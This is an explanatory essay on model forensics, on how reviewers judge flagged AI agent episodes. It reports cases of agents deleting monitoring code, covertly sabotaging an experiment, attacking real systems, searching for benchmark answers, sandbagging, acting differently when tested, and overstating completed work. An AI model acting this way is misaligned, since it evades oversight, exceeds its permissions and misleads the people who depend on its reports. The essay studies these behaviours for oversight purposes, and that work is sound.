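# What human investigators can determine from a flagged AI episode

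## What a reviewer receives and has to decide

Model forensics is the work of finding out why an AI model did something that looked wrong. Companies now let AI models write code, run commands and send messages with little supervision, and use other software to monitor the models and flag behaviour that seems wrong. A person then has to decide what the flag means. The wider field of AI forensics is a little older. Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, gave a first working definition of it as the tools and procedures for extracting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in systems that use AI. They wanted investigators to establish what sequence of events led to a failure, whether malicious actions caused it, who was responsible and whether anyone could have prevented it. They did not ask whether the AI system understood what it was doing,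 which is often the most important question about the agents of 2026.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for research on AI safety), opens with a case in which a company's coding agent deletes the code that monitors its actions. The same deleted lines could have two explanations. The agent may have been trying to speed up a slow program and removed the monitoring code as it would any other code that delayed every step. Or it may have recognised that the code reported on it and removed it to hide what it did next.

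### The agent, the monitor and the transcript

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) analysed one, the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*. The model receives a request, along with any background the surrounding software supplies, chooses an action, carries it out through a tool such as a command line or an email account, reads the result and repeats. Current models usually write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. The transcript is the saved record of the instructions, the model's messages, its tool calls and their results, and any reasoning that was kept. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), a transcript may cover a handful of model calls or thousands of steps, and the reasoning is especially important because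 signs of intent often appear there before any action does.

A monitor is a program, often itself a language model, that reads transcripts and marks the suspicious ones. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents examines both tool use and reasoning within 30 minutes of a session's end, assigns a category and a severity level, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. Those agents can inspect the code behind the company's safeguards and can sometimes try to alter the safeguards, so the example of the deleted monitor is plausible. The reviewer receives an alert that points to a stretch of transcript and gives its category and severity, and then has to work out why the agent acted as it did.

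### Four verdicts

The reviewer chooses among four verdicts. A false alarm means the monitor was wrong, for example because it missed the user's request to delete that module. Benign novelty means the agent did something unusual that broke no instruction and that the user would accept once it was explained. For example, the agent may have deleted the monitoring code as part of moving it to another file. A mistake is a harmful or forbidden action that the model took without realising that it went against what the user wanted. Misalignment is an action the model took although it knew the user or developer would not want it. The distinction between mistakes and misalignment, which *If we had a misalignment warning shot* takes from Shah and colleagues, depends entirely on what the model knew.

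Written rules help most with benign novelty. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, tells its labellers to clear any action that could reasonably belong to a legitimate workflow, and to prefer the innocent label when in doubt. Indirect steps, exploration, harmless clicks, attempts to recover from an error and tidying up at the end all pass. (The study uses "misaligned" more broadly than we do above, to cover any harmful or irrelevant action, whatever the model knew.) This leniency makes less sense for a deleted monitor than for stray clicks, since a capable model with something to hide would tend to act where an innocent purpose is available.

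The knowledge test is easy to apply when the model writes down what it knows. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models into simulated jobs and looked for bad behaviour. In one job, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had objected to an experiment and the project lead had overruled it. The model wrote in its reasoning that cancelling the run would alert the team and that the key was "to intervene subtly". It then swapped the experiment's input file for one full of zeros and reported a successful run. The model interfered in 19 of 20 runs of the scenario. It hid the interference in 11 of them and told the team about it in the other eight. Concealment is good evidence of knowledge, but the definition does not require it, so those eight can still be misalignment if the model knew that the team had decided otherwise.

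Another of their cases is less clear. A fictional company founder asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to tidy a spreadsheet, and the model removed the line recording a $35,000 transfer to the founder himself. It never wrote that it was helping to hide fraud. In another run of the same scenario, it identified the problem and refused to send investors the suspect figure, so it could identify the problem at least sometimes. A reviewer would want to know whether it had also done so when it removed the line, but the transcript doesn't settle that.

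Real incidents can be even harder to judge. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, assessed four incidents from cybersecurity exercises in which Claude broke into real systems. The prompts had stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. On July 30, 2026, the company described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that the internet was a simulation. It later withdrew that assessment and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems.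 During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly reached that conclusion in about 1% of its actions. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack.

Perhaps neither model knew, in the plain sense, that it was doing something its developer would not want, but Anthropic counts both cases as misalignment, calling them "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". The Alignment Forum post classifies similar behaviour differently. Its list of alarming behaviours with benign explanations includes Claude Mythos Preview using methods its users would not endorse, which it attributes to an overzealous drive to finish the task. Anthropic cites reckless actions by that same model as an earlier, milder form of the problem. The two-way test has no obvious place for a model that did not know its developer would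 object but should have. Two careful reviewers could therefore agree on every fact about the deleted monitor and still reach different verdicts, if the agent had ample reason to see what the code was for but never checked.

### What hangs on the answer

If the agent was merely confused, a cheap fix will probably do, such as the post's example of a simple text filter that blocks destructive commands until the user approves them. But a model that meant to remove its monitor will look for a way around the filter, so the company needs stronger and more expensive protection. Lynch and colleagues make the more general point that a model that fails to notice a harm needs different safeguards from one that notices it and goes ahead. The company's changes to training also depend on the reviewer's verdict.

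Wrongly finding a model guilty and wrongly clearing it can both do harm, but the record so far gives reviewers good reason to start out sceptical of guilt. The post collects ten cases in which a closer look at alarming behaviour turned up a benign explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 seemed deceitful when it invented search results in place of defamatory articles about Anthropic, but investigators found that it had taken the articles for an attack on itself of a kind its training had taught it to ignore. DeepSeek R1 underperformed on a mathematics test after reading that high scorers would face consequences in deployment, but it had often interpreted the warning as an instruction to score low. The cases were selected to support an argument, so they are weak evidence of how often alarms are innocent. They do show that innocent explanations can be strange, and that a reviewer who considers only the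 motives a human employee might have will miss some of them.

### What someone has to have saved

None of this is open to investigation unless the evidence survives. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* sets the minimum at the message history and snapshots of the file system. The forensic studies suggest a longer list:

- The full message history, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that the operator gives the model) and the reasoning, where the provider releases it.
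- Snapshots of the files before and after. Without the old version of the deleted module, nobody can check whether a comment at the top explained what it was for.
- Every tool call with its arguments and its result.
- The exact model version and its settings, along with any memory files that the software fed to the model.
- The permissions and network rules in force. When Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reached the website GitHub during a security test and searched a copy of the benchmark for solutions, the argument that followed, as eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reported, was partly about how the testers had configured the environment.

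Partial records can leave questions unanswered, and they can also mislead. The logs from *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), a study of how consistently agents decide financial cases, included the names of the tools but not reliably their arguments or results, so nobody could use them to check whether the evidence had supported a decision. When the software could not find a valid decision in the model's output, it filled in a default, "investigate" or "quarantine". The saved records do not show which decisions were defaults, so a reviewer might attribute a cautious decision to the model when the software had supplied it.

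OpenClaw is a fair example of what an ordinary installation leaves behind. Gruber and Hilgert found that its session transcripts keep messages, tool calls paired with results, and reasoning in one file. Separate runtime logs also record tool calls, and a call that appears in those logs but not in the transcript suggests that something has tampered with the transcript. This check is especially useful when an agent is suspected of removing its own oversight. But OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours, typically when it next starts up, so a reviewer who opens the case two days later may have only the transcript, which the agent could have edited. OpenClaw also doesn't store the context window, the complete text the model had when it acted. Investigators have to reconstruct it from memory files and past edits, and they will miss any change the user made by hand.

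OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning the model's provider sends, and the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini send summaries along with an encrypted version of the full reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert found Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries informative. But anyone who applies the knowledge test to these summaries is reading an edited account, and even full reasoning can omit the considerations that shaped an answer.

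### Why the episode may not run again

Even with everything saved, rerunning an episode often fails to reproduce it. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every variable they could control, but OpenClaw still behaved differently across runs. When asked for a reminder, it might create a scheduled job in one run and edit a file of periodic tasks in another. They trace the variation to the model's partly random choice of words, slight differences in the context the software assembles, and different answers from outside services. Configuration files and folder layouts were the same on every run, but the traces that bear on motive, namely the agent's reasoning, choice of tools and notes, varied.

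Rerunning an episode many times shows how often the agent repeats the behavior. If the agent deletes its monitor in four out of a hundred reruns, the reviewer has learned something about the model's tendencies, but less about the episode that set off the alarm. This also limits what investigators can learn from the field's central technique, which is to change one feature of the situation and observe the result. They have to compare rates, which takes many runs.

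Episodes that involved live services are hard to rerun. A website the agent consulted may have changed, and investigators will not want to repeat an attack on a real company. They can instead have a second language model simulate the outside world by generating plausible tool results. Anthropic did this for its incidents and warned that the simulation may elicit unrepresentative behaviour.

The model itself may also be gone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, note that a provider can update or retire a model between the incident and the investigation without telling anyone. Unlike an examiner of a hard disk, an outside examiner of an AI model usually has no stable copy to work from. They call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact model, configuration and retrieved documents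 that produced it. They say the field still lacks this capability.

### How much depends on access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun organise the subject around what the investigator can access. They imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider, the firm and an outside regulator each investigate. The table shows what each of them has and how much they can determine from it.

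| Access | Evidence in hand | What the investigator can conclude in the example | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ("white-box"): the provider | The model's weights (its learned parameters) and training data, plus deployment records | Tampered training examples led to the steering; high confidence | Certainty, since the methods for tracing behaviour to training are approximate |
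| Partial ("grey-box"): the firm | Logs, prompts, tool calls, stored documents, configuration | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the policy checks ran as configured; medium confidence | Whether training put the behaviour there |
| Text only ("black-box"): the regulator | Inputs, outputs, timing, the reported version | The harmful behaviour is systematic; low confidence | Whether the cause lay in the model or in what it was given to read |

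The example is invented, and the pair graded confidence by their own judgement. They say nobody has tried the framework on a body of real investigations. The ordering is still plausible, and it also applies to the deleted monitor. An outsider with only the text can confirm what the agent reported doing and quote any reasoning that came with it. A company that rents the model can also restore the old files, check the instructions and permissions, and rerun the episode for as long as the provider keeps that version available. Only the developer can read the unedited reasoning of a closed model or search the training data for tasks that rewarded removing slow components.

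Access to evidence becomes more unequal over time. Evidence such as the model's internal activity and the assembled context window disappears first, and survives only if someone set up recording beforehand. The weights and training data last longer, but usually only the provider has them. The party harmed first is therefore often the least able to explain the incident. Outsiders can negotiate for more access if the developer consents. For example, Anthropic's agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

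Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, place less value on full access. They examined the traces that an AI system leaves at each stage of its life and asked whether investigators could use existing forensic techniques to get answers from each one. They judged these techniques sufficient to establish what actions the AI performed, but concluded that linking those actions to what the user had asked requires new techniques for analysing the traces, which investigators can already collect. They advise starting with ordinary documents, audit results and version histories, and often treating the model itself as a last resort, because no reliable method for analysing it exists yet. This advice is in tension with a scheme that assigns the highest confidence to findings made with access to the weights. The two are easier to reconcile if full access helps much more with detecting tampering,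 such as a poisoned file or a swapped model, than with determining what the model knew.

The forensic frameworks have mostly concentrated on tampering. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list poisoned data, planted instructions and a substituted model among the possible causes, along with harm done by a model working normally with no attacker involved. Their list has no separate entry for a model that understood what its user wanted and did something else. *Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the Alignment Forum post, examines that case. Its investigators read the chain of thought for possible motives, then change the model's environment to test them. They have no independent record of the true reason for an action, so their standard of evidence is agreement between separate experiments.

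## What one episode can prove in principle

Any single action is compatible with many motives, so investigators want separate experiments to agree. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats this ambiguity as the core difficulty of model forensics. Biologists have an easier task because they can assume that an animal wants to feed, fight, flee or mate, then infer from its behaviour what it believes about its surroundings. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain.

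The deleted monitor has other possible explanations besides speed and concealment. The agent may have wanted only to please the user and misread a request to tidy up, or it may have taken the whole task for a puzzle in which removing the monitor was the solution. Each explanation combines a goal with a belief, and all of them lead to the same deletion. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes the general point that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its beliefs about the world from behaviour alone, even in principle.

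These explanations predict different behavior in other situations. An agent that cared only about speed would also delete a slow module that reported to nobody, and would leave a fast monitor alone. So an investigator who can run new experiments is much better able to tell the explanations apart than one who can only reread the transcript.

### When the model can recognise a test

New experiments have a limit of their own, because the model may notice that it is in one. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved that finite behavioural testing cannot in general establish whether such a model is aligned. The proof describes a model by its policy, meaning the probability of each action given the interaction so far and any clue about whether this is a test. It rests on three assumptions:

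- The evaluator observes the model in only a finite set of situations.
- The model can make its behaviour depend on clues that it is being tested.
- At least two hypotheses about the model's alignment predict identical behaviour in the tested situations and different behaviour somewhere else.

The probability of any test transcript is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the model's moves, averaged over the clues the model might pick up. If two hypotheses assign the same probability to every move the model could make in the test, they also assign the same probability to every transcript, so no way of scoring the transcripts can separate them. This result depends almost entirely on the third assumption, and a critic could fairly call the theorem a restatement of it. The theorem is still useful because an investigator can use it to identify what would have to change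 for a test to separate the hypotheses.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with a simulated agent that must cross a grid containing lava. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always surrounded the bridge. A safe agent failed in 0.009% of test runs, and an agent that took risky shortcuts whenever guardrails were sparse failed in 0.008%. In new layouts, where the guardrails appeared only half the time, the safe agent failed in 0.024% of runs and the risky agent failed in 48%.

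In a second demonstration, Santos-Grueiro used about 1,500 training examples to teach a small Llama model to give one answer when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told it was deployed. The model did this perfectly on new prompts. But when he reworded that part of the instructions, it gave the intended answer only 15.9% of the time, mostly because it stopped producing a valid answer. Deliberately training a model to switch behaviour can therefore take few examples, but the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces such a model.

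Repeating the same test a thousand more times won't help an investigator tell the two hypotheses apart, since both predict the same results. Adding a new kind of situation can help if the hypotheses predict different results there. The set of situations is still finite, but that particular pair of hypotheses no longer satisfies the third assumption.

The investigator can't remove the model's ability to respond to clues about whether it is being tested, but can remove many of the clues. Santos-Grueiro derives a bound on how much the model's behavior can still differ between a test and real use. Let I be the information the model's observations carry about which setting it is in, with the two equally likely beforehand. Let V be the largest difference between the probability of any outcome in the test and in real use. Then V ≤ √(2I), with I measured in nats (a unit of information like the bit).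 If the observations fully reveal the setting, I is about 0.69. If I is only 0.01, the rate of any action can differ by at most about 14 percentage points. If I is zero, every outcome must be equally likely in both settings.

Investigators can also try to tell apart two hypotheses that predict the same actions by recording the model's internal activity, since the hypotheses may predict different computations. Santos-Grueiro favours this approach but does not claim that current tools are good enough for it.

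The theorem is a bigger obstacle to certifying a model as safe than to reviewing a flagged episode, because certification requires ruling out every hidden alternative. A reviewer usually has a few explanations to choose between and needs an experiment whose result would depend on which one is correct.

### What each kind of evidence allows a reviewer to claim

Researchers often overstate what an experiment shows. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that studies of deception or self-preservation in AI regularly infer intent from a vivid example. They note that the same behaviour can come from an ambiguous instruction, role-play, a trained habit of finishing tasks, or a real internal goal. They propose three levels of evidence, which the table applies to the deleted monitor.

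| Level | What the evidence must establish | A claim it would support | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The behaviour occurs at a certain rate, in a stated setting, under a stated scoring method | The agent deletes its monitor in 4 of 100 runs | Monitoring, follow-up work, public disclosure |
| Functional | The behaviour reliably causes a safety-relevant effect in a plausible deployment | After the deletion, reviewers miss actions they would otherwise have caught | Restrictions on deployment, outside regulation |
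| Causal-mechanistic | Changing a specific factor changes the behaviour, and rival explanations fail their own tests | The agent deletes the module because a comment describes it as reporting to the security team | Safety arguments that must hold in new conditions |

"Functional" refers to consequences in the world, not to how the model works inside. The levels don't have to be established in order. For example, an investigator can find the cause of a behaviour without showing that the behaviour does harm.

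Even the behavioural level takes some care. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same set of model outputs with different language-model judges and different rules for borderline scores, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

Under their scheme, any claim about intent is unsupported without causal-mechanistic evidence. That seems right, but a reviewer with such evidence may still not know whether the model was misaligned. The cause may be a line in the prompt, an internal mechanism or something in training. Suppose the agent stops deleting the module once someone removes the comment about the security team. The comment then caused the deletion, but the agent may have misread it as a note that the module belonged elsewhere, which would make the deletion a mistake.

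Gupta and colleagues accept that behavioural evidence alone can justify precautions, and object only to describing an uncertain finding as settled. On the day of the alert, a company can therefore suspend an agent that deleted its monitor, as long as it doesn't announce that the agent was scheming. This addresses the objection that waiting for good evidence is dangerous when the possible harm is enormous. Tobacco companies and fossil fuel producers, for example, spent decades asking for more evidence.

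### How findings add up

Reviewers can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a finding should change their view. The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from a real monitoring programme.

Suppose 2% of the episodes a monitor escalates to human reviewers involve misalignment. Out of 1,000 escalated episodes, 20 involve misalignment and 980 have more innocent explanations. A reviewer finds that the agent in one of these episodes left the deletion out of its final report. Suppose this omission occurs in 60% of misaligned episodes and 20% of innocent ones, which makes it three times as likely under misalignment. It would appear in 12 of the 20 misaligned episodes and 196 of the 980 innocent ones. The probability that this episode involves misalignment is now 12 out of 208, or about 6%.

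The calculation is quicker with odds. The starting odds are 1 to 49, and each independent finding of this strength multiplies them by three:

- One finding gives odds of 3 to 49, or about 6%.
- Three findings give 27 to 49, or about 36%.
- Six findings give 729 to 49, or about 94%.

The starting figure matters a great deal. If 20% of escalated episodes were misalignment, the same three findings would bring the probability to 87%.

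Findings are "independent" here if, once we know whether the episode was misalignment, seeing one doesn't change the probability of seeing the others. Findings that share a confound are not independent. Suppose that in 2% of the innocent episodes the agent believed its task was a game about evading a monitor, and that this belief produced all three findings. Everything else is as before, including that each finding appears in 20% of innocent episodes overall. All three findings now occur together in about 26 of the 980 innocent episodes, compared with about 8 under independence, and still in about 4 of the 20 misaligned ones. The probability of misalignment given all three is then about 14%, rather than 36%. If the three findings always appeared together, the second and third would add no information and the probability would stay at 6%.

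If an investigator runs three experiments in the same unconvincing simulation, evaluation awareness could distort all of them. A biased judge that scores all three could also distort the results. This is why *If we had a misalignment warning shot* asks for several lines of evidence with different weaknesses.

A test that finds nothing may also be very weak evidence. If a misaligned agent would try to cover its tracks in only one run out of ten, and an innocent agent never would, then seeing no cover-up in a single run lowers a 2% probability of misalignment to 1.8%. The post recommends updating very little on a failed prediction unless the test has detected the behaviour in a positive control, meaning a case where the behaviour is known to be present.

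### Whether a model has a motive to find

The arithmetic assumes that each episode either was misalignment or was not. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* questions this in a passage that came mostly from Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. A model may be "split-brained", holding a belief while processing one word but not while processing another. One part of the model may drive an action while another part registers that the action is wrong. Lindsey also separates the assistant character that users talk to from the underlying language model, which may influence the character's answers in ways the character is unaware of. If Claude blackmails someone in a test, it isn't obvious that the character is unethical in general.

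The post's reply draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. On this view, a motive is any simple, easily described factor that helps explain the model's behaviour across many contexts. If "it wants to finish the task" predicts what an agent does in fifty varied situations, finishing the task is its motive, whatever its internal workings.

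This works fairly well for motives, and it gives investigators something to test. It works less well for knowledge, which investigators need to establish to tell a mistake from misalignment. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 often continued an attack in simulated reruns of a real incident. When researchers questioned it separately about the same situation, the model answered that the attack would harm real people. A drive to complete the task predicts the attack. The model's answers suggest that it knew it was doing harm, but its conduct suggests that this knowledge had little effect on its actions.

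*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* raises a similar problem for models that only produce text. When such a model contradicts itself, there is no obvious way to tell which statement reflects what it believes. With an agent, an investigator can at least give more weight to what it does. That is a sensible rule for predicting the next episode, but it partly assumes, rather than shows, that the agent's actions reveal what it knows.

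### What would convince an outsider

An investigator who reaches a verdict still has to persuade people who weren't involved, such as the executives who could withdraw the model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025) that evidence from a model's internals won't persuade them on its own. He imagines a tool that reads the model's internal state and reports that a planned action would have terrible consequences and is unlikely to be an accident. In his example, no human can see how the harm would come about, even after an explanation. Greenblatt thinks decision-makers would not take drastic action on such a report, even if the tool had excellent scientific support, and would need to see the model do something they could recognise as bad. Buck, commenting on the post, explained that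 Greenblatt mainly has in mind a really dangerous action, as opposed to text about what the model might do.

If Greenblatt is right, internal evidence may be investigators' best way to distinguish between two explanations that predict the same behaviour, but it is also the evidence least likely to persuade anyone.

Several people disagreed with Greenblatt or qualified his argument. Rohin Shah replied that researchers would use a model's internals to find bad behaviour that anyone could see, a use of those methods that Greenblatt had already listed as a good one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had a more basic disagreement. In an essay that Greenblatt quotes in the comments, Amodei says we lack solid real-world evidence of AI deception because we can't catch models thinking deceitful thoughts.

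The best objection came from Francesca Gomez, who compared internal evidence to an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Doctors sometimes treat a patient who has no outward symptoms because of an EEG alone, since enough earlier cases have linked the pattern to illness. Investigators could trust a reading of a model's internals in the same way if such readings had first predicted misbehaviour that people could observe. Greenblatt concedes much of this in a footnote, writing that malign internal reasoning could suffice if it also predicted the model's behaviour well.

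But model forensics has few confirmed cases of misalignment to learn from, whereas doctors had many confirmed cases. Gomez herself expects the method to persuade only people who sincerely want to detect misbehaviour. For now, Greenblatt's advice seems safer to follow for anyone preparing a case against a model. Internal evidence can support a particular interpretation of what the model did.

### Is overclaiming misalignment?

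In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Greenblatt argued that plenty of bad behaviour was already visible. He described models that oversell their work, play down problems and say tasks are finished when they aren't. He had mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long, difficult tasks whose results were hard to check. He calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that training rewarded work that looked good to an imperfect grader.

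In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it acknowledged that it had not. In another case, a model ran a script to set up some new machines, received error messages showing that the script had failed, and reported that the task was done.

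Greenblatt's main evidence that this goes beyond incompetence is how readily the models admit the gaps. When asked whether it has completed all its instructions, a model typically answers at once that it hasn't. He takes this as a sign that it may have known "at some level" all along. As he partly acknowledges, this inference has a weakness, because the question prompts the model to look again. The answer therefore shows that the model could recognise the gap, but not that it had done so when it wrote its report. The failed setup script is stronger evidence because the model had received the error messages before it reported success.

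The opposing view is that much of this is limited ability. Wei Dai distinguishes an AI that doesn't try very hard from one that tries and makes "innocent" mistakes, and thinks the second may be the more serious safety problem because it is harder to see. Greenblatt himself says that many of his examples mix the two. Models tended to stop early as they approached the limit of the text they could handle at once, and this became less of a problem with Opus 4.6, which could handle five times as much. That could mean the models had been losing track of long tasks, or equally that training had taught them to wrap up before they ran out of room.

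An AI company employee called Sam took an intermediate position in the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He accepted the description but put "misaligned" in quotation marks, because he thought the models were following simple learned habits rather than pursuing a strategy. He considered this less frightening and easier to detect than a model that schemes against its developers. Greenblatt also doubts that the models have a coherent hidden goal, so the two disagree mainly about what "misaligned" should cover. If a motive is whatever simple factor predicts behaviour across contexts, a drive to look successful qualifies. Under the stricter test of what the model knew, the failed setup script probably counts as misalignment, but the unfinished conversion might not.

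*If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that single episodes may never settle whether a model is struggling or cutting corners, and proposes measuring how the rate of overclaiming changes with conditions such as task difficulty and oversight. Difficulty alone would be weak evidence, since both kinds of model would do worse on hard tasks. A change with oversight would be more informative. Greenblatt reports something similar. When an AI reviewer pointed out unfinished work, the models often made excuses, but they responded much more readily when a human user merely hinted at it. Limited ability doesn't explain that difference well, although his report is one user's impression and not a measured rate.

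## Experiments on how well people read model reasoning

Greenblatt's examples, like the knowledge test, depend on a person reading what a model wrote and working out why it acted as it did. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured how well people do a small part of this. They gave 80 people the same 50 multiple-choice questions about chains of thought from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. For each question, readers saw a marked target sentence and had to pick which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would make the model write a different target sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

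### The sprint question

In one question, the model was working out how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options were:

- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: an announcement that the model will begin with the components of the problem

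The answer is C. Without that sentence, the model continued with "So first, maybe I should find" instead. The answer isn't B, even though it is the only option that contains the number 60, because the model could still read that number in the problem.

To find the correct answers, Levy and colleagues deleted only one earlier sentence and had the model write the target sentence again. The model always used its most likely next word, so chance could not cause a difference. A second language model rated how close the old and new sentences were in meaning, on a scale up to 10. Ratings of 2 or below counted as a change, and ratings of 8 or above counted as no change. The researchers discarded anything in between. They checked 200 ratings by hand and agreed with all of them. Each question offered one sentence whose removal changed the target and three whose removal did not. Readers also saw the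 beginning of the new target sentence as a hint.

The best reader answered 48% of the questions correctly and the worst 12%. Technical background, education and time spent on each question made no measurable difference to accuracy. On half of the questions, at least 50% of readers chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only about 40% of the time.

Readers scored 38% on DeepSeek's reasoning and 21% on Qwen's. The Qwen score is below chance, so something was drawing readers to the wrong sentences, and repetition is a likely cause. In a problem about sheep, readers most often chose the sentence giving Charleston four times as many sheep as Seattle, but the model had repeated that fact just before the target. A fact that appears twice can look unimportant under this test because the model can read the other copy, so a reader who picks it may still have followed the arithmetic.

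Some of the answers are strange, though, and repetition doesn't explain them. In a problem about buying glasses, the model finished its sums and wrote "Wait, is that right?" When the researchers removed the opening filler phrase "Okay, let's see." from the reasoning, the model skipped this check and went straight to its conclusion, which few people would guess.

### From arithmetic to incidents

The experiment differed from incident review in three ways. Both models solved all the school arithmetic problems, so the deletions changed the next sentence but may never have changed the answer. The readers were members of the public with degrees rather than professional model investigators. Most importantly, they judged the influence of single sentences, whereas a reviewer wants to know whether an agent knew it was breaking a rule.

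Suppose the agent that deleted its monitor had written that the module reports to the security team. The reviewer can be fairly confident that the agent had this information, whether or not that sentence influenced the next one. But the reviewer can't tell from reading alone that the agent deleted the module *because* it reports to the security team. The experiment casts doubt on the second inference and has little bearing on the first.

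Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) came closer to the reviewer's problem in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* by studying which reasoning steps affect the final answer, although their readers were AI judges. They estimated each step's effect by restarting the model many times from that point. Only about 2% of a small model's steps changed the chance of reaching its original answer by more than ten percentage points. One geometry solution contained two steps, worded almost identically, about a possible earlier mistake. The first made no difference, but the second uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

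The best off-the-shelf judge scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Specially trained judges reached roughly half of that maximum when the final answer was wrong, and 10% to 20% when it was right. Wrong answers often appeared abruptly in the last step, which is easy to spot, so the gap may not mean that errors in general are easier to find.

Du and colleagues also found fewer influential steps on easy problems. Levy and colleagues drew their questions from one of the easiest sets, so there may have been few such steps for people to find. People might do better at finding them in agents' work, which is often harder, but nobody seems to have tested this.

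A passage that looks like deliberation may come after the model has decided. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before they stop reasoning, and that the remaining steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. If agents behave similarly, a reviewer could read a paragraph in which the agent weighs the arguments for deleting the monitor and wrongly conclude that it made the decision there.

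Reading this material is also hard work. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people, in four groups, to rate different kinds of reasoning text. DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning had the lowest average interpretability rating, 3.39 out of 5, and scored 4.59 out of 5 for mental effort.

### How often two readers agree

Levy and colleagues could mark answers right or wrong because they had run the deletions. Most studies of agent transcripts have no such answer key, so they measure whether two people give the same label. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

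κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two readers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A value of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers conventionally call agreement above 0.6 substantial.

Suppose two reviewers each read 100 flagged episodes, each label ten as misalignment, and agree on 90 of the 100. They would agree on 82 by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82), so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.08 divided by 0.18, or 0.44. Both chose misalignment for only five episodes, and only one of them chose it for another ten. If each had applied the label to half the episodes, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8. Misalignment is probably rare among alerts, so a monitoring team that reports only raw agreement will look more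 reliable than it is.

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, give the most detailed account of people labelling agent transcripts. They paid 247 online workers to read conversations in which one AI agent tried to get a proposal past another. The workers answered up to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had made a threat or had refused an instruction. Two people read each of 53 transcripts, and they agreed on 68% of answers, with a kappa of 0.27. Kappa was highest for threats, at 0.39, and only 0.08 for refusals.

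Unclear instructions caused much of the disagreement. The researchers examined 48 cases in which people had rejected the AI scorer's label. Twelve were real mistakes by the scorer, and almost all the others came from ambiguous wording. For example, the scorer counted any offer to change the proposal, while people stopped counting once the other agent had rejected it. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a similar problem in a game where agents could deceive one another. Most disagreements between its three human labellers and its AI classifier concerned which agent had first suggested a plan or whether an act still counted if the agent was more open later. The labellers agreed more with one another than with the classifier, scoring 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two readers.

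Reviewers deciding whether the deleted monitor was a mistake or misalignment would face similar disputes. An agent that removes the module and then mentions the removal in its final report has been open, in a sense, but two reviewers could easily disagree about how much that matters. Written rules can settle such questions in advance only if someone anticipated them.

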